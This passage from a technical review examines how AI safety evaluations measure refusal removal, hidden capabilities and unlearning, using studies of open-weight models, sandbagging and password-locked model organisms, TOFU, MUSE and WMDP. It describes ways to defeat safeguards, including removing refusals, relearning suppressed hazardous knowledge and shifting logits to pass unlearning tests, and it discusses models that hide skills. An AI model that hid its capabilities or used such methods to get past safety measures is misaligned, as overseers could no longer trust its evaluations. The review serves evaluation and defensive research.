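Testing models with their refusals removed matters even more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what three major developers of such models had published by mid-2025. Meta reported assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 included a short evaluation that found low compliance with requests about subjects such as crime and fraud. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its models. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that any of the three had tested a model with its refusals removed. The companies may have run tests they didn't publish, and their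 practices may have changed since.

### Recognizing harm and being able to cause it

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can also weaken its refusals by accident. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside the model when refusals weaken this way. They fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless material, including general instructions, programming tasks, mathematics problems and medical exam questions, which produced 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

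A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them. To tell which, the researchers trained a linear probe on each original model's activations. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen so that harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. The researchers then applied the probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models.

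At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 models. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher at least 99.8% of the time, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the model starts its answer, where the scores of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. The 84 models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the other 54. Within a model, the harmful requests it went on to answer had generally moved the most.

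The near-perfect scores partly reflect the choice of requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes may have picked up differences in style. On requests from other sources, the probes ranked a random pair of harmful and harmless requests correctly only 83–96% of the time, even in the original models. The models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues also stress that a probe shows what information is present in a model's activations, not whether the model uses it.

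This is evidence that the models still recognize harm, not that they can cause it. Most people can tell that a question about making a nerve agent is dangerous, even though they couldn't answer it. A model that had lost all its knowledge of advanced chemistry could probably still recognize the question as harmful. The study therefore helps explain how refusals weaken, but it can't show whether refusal training left dangerous knowledge in place.

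The answers provide some indirect evidence of what the models know. The fine-tuning data was harmless and probably taught the models little about the harmful requests, so most of the content of their answers must have come from earlier training. But the judges recorded only whether a model complied and didn't check whether its answers were correct.

### Revealing a capability or teaching it

Most ways of bringing out a hidden capability involve further training, which may teach the capability instead of revealing it. In the formula, the training may increase c as well as g. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this problem about earlier work on undoing safety training, and they used password-locked models partly to avoid it.

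Taylor and colleagues' results show that passwords don't completely solve the problem. Two models with nothing hidden also gained about 10 percentage points on a test after training on a single demonstration. One of the locked models gained about 35 points on a set of hacking exercises, although its password raised its score by only 13, so at least 22 of those points came from something other than the skill that the password unlocked. The training may have taught the model something, or drawn out an ability that it didn't normally show even with the password.

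Tic-tac-toe was a clearer case of teaching. After a single demonstration, most models won nearly every game, whether or not they had been locked. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves from the demonstration.

The amount of information in the training data helps to show whether training taught a model a skill or brought out one it already had. A demonstration of tic-tac-toe against a predictable opponent contains everything a model needs to win. But one solved programming problem doesn't contain the solutions to thousands of others, so a model that can solve them after training on that one must have already had most of the skill. The same reasoning applies to the refusal direction, which is too small to contain the answers a model gives when that direction is removed.

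Some methods recover hidden capabilities without training the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that researchers recovered locked skills in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by changing their activations but not their weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that its method worked as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. These results make it hard to argue that the skills came from further training, although a change to the activations could add some information if researchers derived it from correct answers.

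The most direct control is a model that never learned the material. Let n be the amount of further training that a refusing model needs to reach a certain score, and n₀ the amount needed by a similar model that was pretrained without the relevant data. The useful quantity is the ratio

R = n / n₀.

If the capability is gone, R should be about 1. If R is far below 1, the further training mostly revealed a capability the model already had. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* used this kind of control for chess and molecules. The control is expensive for a large assistant because it requires filtering the pretraining data and training a second model from scratch.

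*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how large n₀ can be. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. A 300-token demonstration is a millionth of that amount of text. If a refusing model gave expert answers across such a subject after a few demonstrations, the demonstrations could hardly have taught it the subject.

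This comparison mixes different subjects, since Greenblatt and colleagues' demonstrations covered areas such as programming and mathematics. A proper control would use the same subject and the same test for both models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a model without the knowledge in its weights may still help someone who has the right documents.

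### When relearning is slow

A model that relearns a subject slowly may have lost its knowledge of that subject or become harder to teach. The evidence comes from *DETER*, which compared filtering medical text out of the training data with filtering it and also suppressing the subject.

The filter removed the fifth of the pretraining text that was most medical. For the suppressed models, the researchers added a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then trained all the models on medical research papers and counted the training tokens each needed to predict unseen papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text.

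They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representations of a subject. They applied it to the filtered models after pretraining. The table gives the tokens needed, in millions.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression ÷ filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
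| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

Suppression during pretraining more than doubled the training required at every model size, compared with either alternative. The last column gives R, with the filtered model, which never learned the material, as the control. If relearning time depended only on how much knowledge was missing, R could never be much above 1, because no model can be missing more of the material than the control. Values of 3 to 20 suggest that suppression made medicine harder to learn.

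Part of the difference may come from how well the models performed before further training. No filter is perfect, so the models that were only filtered still learned some medicine, and the suppressed models started out worse. But starting performance can't explain the whole difference. At 521 million parameters, RMU left its model slightly worse at medical questions than suppression did, yet that model needed only a tenth as much training to recover. In a variant of the method at 224 million parameters, the suppressed model was much worse at predicting medical text before further training but caught up sooner. The paper leaves open why suppression works, including whether the suppressed models have less medical knowledge left or just organize it differently.

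A model can also resist training meant to elicit a capability it still has. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a model whose reasoning showed that it kept a skill, even though it resisted prompts and brief further training. So although fast relearning is good evidence that a capability was present, slow relearning is weaker evidence that it was absent.

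The filtered models in *DETER* caught up after about 100,000 tokens, which also seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted 300 million. The most likely reason is that the papers used different tests. *DETER* measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers, and a model can improve at that by picking up their vocabulary and style without learning many facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of the filtered subject. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller, so the unfiltered model they had to match had probably learned less medicine.

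Even the most resistant model in *DETER* caught up after 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used to pretrain it. Evaluators who report how much training a model withstood should also report their criterion for recovery. Correct answers to questions that weren't in the training data are a better criterion than fluent text on the subject.

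## Judging claims that a model has unlearned something

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the forget set. Companies might use it to remove private records, copyrighted books or dangerous knowledge, because retraining a large model from scratch usually costs too much. The natural test is to compare the result with a model trained without the forget set. Many claims of success rest instead on evidence that the model no longer gives certain answers, which is easier to show.

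### The formal standard

Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the rest of D. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so training on R could produce many slightly different models. An unlearning method takes a model trained on D and returns an altered one. Yoon and colleagues follow earlier work in calling the unlearning exact if the altered model has the same probability distribution as a model trained on R. Approximate unlearning requires only that

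Dist(unlearned, retrained) ≤ τ,

where Dist measures the distance between the two distributions and τ is a tolerance. The distance can be between weights or between answers. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), for example, uses the average distance between the two models' predictions on a general test set.

A popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can depend on any one person's data. For every set S of possible outcomes, it requires

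Pr(unlearned in S) ≤ e^ε Pr(retrained in S) + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. The δ leaves room for rare outputs. If the outcomes are sampled answers and δ is 0.001, a model that reveals a forgotten fact once in a thousand samples can meet the standard, even if the retrained model never reveals it.

A sensible tolerance must also allow for differences between retrained models. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught made-up facts to nine small open models and built each reference by repeating the training without the forget set. When they rebuilt the references, the loss on individual facts changed, with a 90th percentile change of 0.93 nats overall and 2.92 nats in the noisiest model family. An unlearned model that differs from one reference by this much may be no further from it than a second reference would be, so an evaluator needs several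 references.

### Refusal, suppression and the missing forget set

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at this standard. They call a method suppression if it lowers the likelihood of chosen answers, obfuscation if it scrambles a model's internal representations of a subject, editing if it overwrites facts, and refusal if it teaches the model to decline. They agree that all of these can be useful, but object that a shared name lets researchers promise one thing and measure another. If a benchmark counts missing answers, methods that block answers will rank highest, and researchers will work on better ways of blocking answers.

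A company might train a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. If the other company demands that its data be unlearned, a model that refuses the original problems will pass a test that checks only whether the answers are missing. But the data may also have made the model better at mathematics in general, and by the formal standard it should lose whatever part of that improvement a model retrained without the data would lack. The standard also allows the model to give an answer if the retrained model would have learned the same fact from other data.

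The argument is convincing for deletion requests, where somebody can list the documents. Such a list rarely exists for dangerous knowledge. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making has to decide whether this covers only step-by-step instructions or also much of chemistry, which Yoon and colleagues treat as a question of policy. Without a forget set, there is no retrained model to compare against, so nobody can test a claim that a model has unlearned bomb-making in their sense of the term.

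This strict usage puts most work on dangerous knowledge under labels such as "suppression", whether the result is a filter that anyone with the weights can delete or a change that would take millions of tokens of training to undo. For misuse, how hard the change is to undo matters more than whether the model resembles a hypothetical one that never learned the knowledge.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) rates equivalence to a retrained model as the minimum meaningful defense for hazardous knowledge, and finds that none of the methods it reviews achieves this. But equivalence isn't always the strongest defense, as *DETER*'s suppressed models showed.

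A developer can partly avoid the problem by defining the forget set as the documents a published filter flags, much as *Deep Ignorance* did. That makes the claim testable, but it is then about the flagged documents and only indirectly about the danger. When full retraining is impossible, Yoon and colleagues suggest specifying a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the data was added. They also accept qualified terms such as "behavior unlearning" as a compromise, if researchers say exactly what they guarantee.

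### Three benchmarks

TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, and a model trained on all of them has to forget some of the authors, often 20. In MUSE, models have to forget news articles or books, and are tested on both word-for-word recall and knowledge of the contents. Success on WMDP, the multiple-choice questions Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure knowledge, means a lower score. TOFU and MUSE come with reference models retrained without the material to be forgotten, but WMDP doesn't define a set of training data that a reference model could leave out.

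Even a benchmark with a reference model can be misleading. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is based on the ratio of the probability a model assigns to several wrong answers to the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one. Evaluators calculate this ratio for every forget question in both the unlearned model and the reference model, then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of ratios come from the same distribution. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is best.

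Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to try to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 1% of TOFU. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03. The model still failed the test, because −5.03 means a p-value of about 0.00001, a detectable difference from the reference. But the score had improved a great deal with little sign of forgetting, and in the paper's examples the model still gave the original answers word for word. When they calculated the score from the original answers instead of paraphrases, it was −31.05.

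Their alternative, FADE, samples 100 answers per question from each model and measures how much less likely the other model finds them. This estimates

KL(retrained‖unlearned) + KL(unlearned‖retrained).

A model that always refuses scores badly because it assigns very little probability to the retrained model's fluent guesses. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning.

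### Leakage over repeated samples

Most tests of unlearning rely on greedy decoding alone. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered in 2023 to forget Harry Potter, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything, but with sampling, the upper confidence bound on the leak rate exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

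With 1,024 samples and 99% confidence, an upper bound above 10% requires about 80 leaking answers, or 8%. The bound is therefore high because the model still gave correct answers fairly often, not just because the sample was small. It is harder to judge whether the unlearning failed, because the forget set is unclear. The internet is full of discussion of Harry Potter, so a model not trained on the books could probably still name his best friends.

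Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when someone keeps asking. If S_1 to S_k are the scores of k independent answers, and a higher score means a more revealing answer, then

leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)].

Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k samples. The estimate uses 200 samples per question and averages the highest score over every possible set of k. For example, if three samples score 0, 0.5 and 1, the three possible pairs have highest scores of 0.5, 1 and 1, so leak@2 is about 0.83. When every score is 0 or 1, this is the same as Chen and colleagues' estimate of the chance of at least one success in k tries.

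The TOFU test used versions of Llama 3.2 1B that were supposed to have forgotten 20 authors. An answer scored 1 if a separate language model judged that it implied the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. One of the best-known unlearning methods is negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the forget set's answers relative to the original model. As an answer becomes less likely, NPO pushes against it less, much as refusal training does. With the settings in this test, the push drops to about 18% of its initial strength once the answer's probability has fallen to 1% of its original value.

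Leakage from the NPO model rose from 0.206 with one sample to 0.745 with 128 samples. Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 hardly changed leakage, probably because such a low top-p usually leaves only the most probable token. Raising top-p to 1 increased leakage even at a temperature of 0.2. On MUSE's news articles, temperature also had an effect, but top-p had a larger one.

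Scholten and colleagues had proposed adding a penalty to NPO that makes the model's answers to forget questions less varied. The penalty reduced leakage in their own tests, but in Reisizadeh and colleagues' test, NPO with the penalty leaked slightly more than NPO alone, reaching 0.764 with 128 samples.

### How much of the leakage is guessing

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods provide only an illusion of forgetting. But they also tested a reference model retrained without the data on the 20 invented authors, and its leakage score was 0.169 with one sample and 0.622 with 128. This model must have guessed the answers, unless the scoring model marked wrong answers as correct. Many of the answers are easy to guess. For example, one question asks what genre an author writes in, and there are few likely genres. The reference model had also learned what such biographies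 tend to contain from 180 other invented authors.

The table gives each model's leakage and its excess over the reference. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest. BLUR-NPO, LoUK and RULE are newer methods.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 128 | Excess at k = 1 | Excess at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | +0.119 | +0.264 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | +0.092 | +0.213 |
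| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | +0.037 | +0.123 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | −0.120 | −0.020 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | −0.168 | −0.581 |

Most of NPO's 0.745 is therefore leakage that a model with no knowledge of the authors would also produce, and only the excess of 0.123 is evidence of memory. The original model's excess was 0.264, so NPO closed about half of the gap when measured with 128 samples, and about 70% when measured with one. The unlearning is incomplete, but far from the near-total failure one might infer from 0.745 alone.

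The excess is too large to be sampling noise. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the measurement 25 times for one model, and the standard deviation with 128 samples was only 0.007. (They label that model RULE, but the values match those for GradDiff.) But they report only one reference, and a second might have scored somewhat better or worse.

Subtracting the score of the reference model, which had not learned the material, makes NPO look worse at unlearning under greedy decoding than under sampling. NPO answered 19.0% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding and 20.5% with a single random sample, while the reference answered 8.3% and 16.8%. NPO's excess over the reference was therefore 10.7 percentage points with greedy decoding and 3.7 with sampling.

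On MUSE's news articles, NPO's leakage rose from 0.23 to 0.94, but the published table leaves out the reference model, so readers can't subtract correct guesses. The sample answers suggest that some correct answers were guesses. When asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666, the reference model gave the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries. It also gave the correct number of jobs that Vodafone planned to cut, 11,000, which is harder to guess and may have come from another article in its training data.

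Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that once a sampled answer starts correctly, the model assigns a higher probability to the rest of it. For a question about the price of a driving test, the probability of the correct next digit rose from 0.18 at the start to 0.86 near the end. Without the same measurement on the reference model, this rise is weak evidence of memory, because the price was £45.50 and any model might assign a high probability to a zero after "£45.5".

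Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average excess. A model that remembers half of the authors and refuses to discuss the others could have the same average leakage as the reference model. Evaluators should therefore compare the two models question by question.

### Scoring below the reference

Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower leakage as better at every number of samples, k. By the formal standard, however, a model that leaks much less than the reference has also failed, because a model that never knew the facts would guess them more often. BLUR-NPO and RULE both leak less than the reference at k = 128, which indicates that they actively suppress the correct answers. LoUK nearly matches the reference at k = 128 but leaks far less at k = 1, so matching it at a single value of k isn't enough to show unlearning.

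The way RULE works explains its very low score. After an initial round of unlearning, it samples 20 answers to each forget question, adds the correct ones to the forget set and trains the model against them. It then repeats this process twice. Because it adds every correct answer, whether the model remembered it or guessed it, RULE also trains the model not to guess correctly.

A model that always avoids the right answer can reveal it. Suppose a question has four equally plausible answers. A model with no knowledge would have about a 10^-16 chance of avoiding the right one 128 times in a row. Someone who repeatedly sees the other three answers, but never the fourth, can work out which one the developer wanted to hide.

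RULE may still be the better choice for a developer who only wants certain answers to be rare. Its score on questions about the remaining authors was 0.397, slightly above the reference's 0.382, so the suppression did not appear to lower performance on those questions.

NPO lowered the model's WMDP score by breaking the model. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 26%, about what random guessing gives, however many samples the researchers took. When they asked for written answers instead, the model scored zero for leakage because it produced gibberish. One reply to a question about a fungus on peanuts drifted into a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, and the original model 12%.

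Reisizadeh and colleagues describe this as over-forgetting, although in a caption in the same paper they call NPO a robust unlearning method on WMDP. If a model can't write a sentence on the subject, its score of zero is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a model never trained on biology would more likely give a fluent wrong answer.

### Why matching answers is not enough

Even a close match with the reference may depend on how the evaluator words the questions. Yang and Yeung selected unlearned models that looked adequate when compared with the reference on wordings from the training data. On new wordings, these models' loss on the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned. A lower loss means that a model assigns the answer a higher probability, so these models retained much of what they were supposed to forget. The gap is about three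 times the 0.93 nats by which retrained references differ.

Yang and Yeung also designed a test that allows for guessing without requiring a retrained reference. It compares the facts the model was meant to forget with invented facts of the same kind that it never saw, and measures both against the base model from before the facts were added. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, the test rejected the model that still had the facts every time and accepted the retrained reference 44 times. On TOFU, however, it rejected every candidate, and they conclude that it can't set a valid threshold there.

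Passing the test is also weak evidence of forgetting. Only 28% of the unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to models that had never learned the facts.

Yang and Yeung then tried to fool their own tests by subtracting 10 from the logits of the answers the model was meant to forget. This divides the odds of those answers by about 22,000. In 12 of the 45 cases, it was enough to pass every test based on the model's outputs. The rest of the network was unchanged, so it still contained all the facts. Detecting this kind of suppression requires training the model further or examining its internals.

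### Relearning from harmless data

Unlearned models can recover forgotten material after further training on data that doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similar sentence structure in the new data mattered more than a shared subject, which earlier researchers had thought worked best.

Researchers made Llama 2 7B forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark and tested whether it could still name them from details such as a birthplace and date of birth. They then trained it further, either on other questions about those ten authors or on questions about the names of different authors, worded much like the test questions.

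After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training the model on one training set brought back none of the names, even though that set contained them. Training on a second set brought them back after a few steps. An evaluator who had tried only the first set might have concluded that the names were gone.

The researchers think this happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrases around the names, such as "The full name of the author is". When training on similar sentences restored the phrases, the model produced the names again. Refusal training has a similar weakness, since it acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. The researchers also tried unlearning with safety training methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, and found them far more vulnerable to this kind of relearning than methods designed for unlearning.

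This is strong evidence that the names were still in the weights, because the second set didn't contain them and a model could hardly guess a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The main experiments don't include a retrained model that went through the same further training, but that matters little when the answers are this hard to guess.

It matters more in the same researchers' experiments on WMDP and two other benchmarks, which measured how much the relearned model's answers overlapped with the original model's. On questions about Harry Potter, training on meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") restored about as much overlap as training on descriptions of the character. Filler can't teach a model about Harry Potter, so the knowledge may have been there all along. But the further training may also have repaired some general damage from unlearning, and a working model's answers will share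 more words with the originals even when they are wrong.

A failure to relearn is harder to interpret than a success. When the researchers reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer came back after 50 steps of unlearning. The model may have lost the names, or the unlearning may have suppressed them across more wordings.

Many researchers run a harsher test and train the model on part of the forget set itself. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), the team behind leak@k, did this with MUSE's news articles. After 75 training steps, an NPO model's score for word-for-word recall rose from 0.3 to 41.5 out of 100. Some of that rise may come from text the model learned during those steps rather than text it had retained. Models unlearned with GradDiff and another method, SimNPO, reached 73.2 and 78.9, well above the 56.3 that the original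 model scored before any unlearning, so they must have learned some of the text from the further training. Giving the same 75 steps to a model retrained without the articles would show how much a model can learn from them.

### Answers in the hidden states

The same study looked for forgotten answers inside the network. At each layer, the researchers trained a new output layer, called a probe, to turn the model's activations into written answers. They trained the probe on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the rest. On all three benchmarks, the probes recovered a lot of material that most of the models no longer gave in ordinary answers. For example, when asked what year a party took place, the NPO model answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005.

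The researchers also offer a theorem to explain how this can happen. Let R be the final hidden state and W the matrix that turns it into logits. Suppose that there is a direction v for which Wv has nearly the same value for every token. Moving R along v then adds nearly the same amount to every logit, and softmax cancels it out. If S is the content of the answer and Z the next token, the theorem states that

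I(S; Z | question) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S),

where I is mutual information, ε measures how unequal the entries of Wv are, and μ_S is the average position along v for each answer. If ε is zero, differences along v have no effect on the output, however much they reveal to a probe.

The conclusion is right, but the proof assumes that the hidden state contains random noise independent of the question, whereas in the researchers' setup the question and the text so far completely determine the hidden state. The theorem's lower bound on the information in the hidden state also counts information about the answer that is already in the question. Yang and Yeung's altered logits support the same conclusion more simply, because altering the logits leaves every hidden state unchanged.

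The experiment lacks a control because the researchers didn't probe a model retrained without the forgotten data. A probe's correct answer may come from the model's activations, a lucky guess or the probe's own training. Each probe is a full output layer with over 100 million weights, and its test questions can concern the same authors or articles as its training questions. Probing a retrained model would show how many correct answers to expect without any memory of the data. If probes recovered 25% of the answers from an unlearned model and 15% from the retrained one, only the extra 10 points would be evidence of memory. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the better baseline of retrained models, and also finds that successful unlearning at the output doesn't guarantee that the hidden states match.

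A probe that finds nothing may be too weak. The unlearning method RMU did well against simple linear probes in earlier work, but the probes that write full answers recovered much more from models trained with it. When a probe finds an answer, an evaluator still has to test how easily someone could get the model itself to give it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues used their probes to build an unlearning method, PARS, which trains a model to make the probes fail. It was harder to reverse than competing methods, with a recall score of 26.8 after relearning, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to resist relearning. (They describe this as a 61% reduction, but the two scores give 35%.) But training against the probes makes them less useful as a test, because the model may still contain the information in a form that kind of probe can't detect.

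### The evidence each claim requires

The table lists what an evaluator needs in order to support or refute each claim about a fact or subject a model is supposed to have lost.

| Claim | Evidence required | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely says it | Many samples per question, with questions and decoding settings that match actual use, and a judge with known error rates | A leak rate reliably above the agreed limit under those conditions |
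| Nobody can easily make the model say it | Attempts with reworded questions, disabled refusals and several kinds of further training, compared with the same attempts on a model that never had the knowledge | Recovery from data that doesn't contain the answers, or with much less training than the comparison model needs |
| The model matches one that never knew it | Several retrained references, compared question by question on new wordings and at several values of k, with the same relearning and hidden-state tests on every model | A difference in either direction that is larger than the differences between the references, including too few correct guesses |
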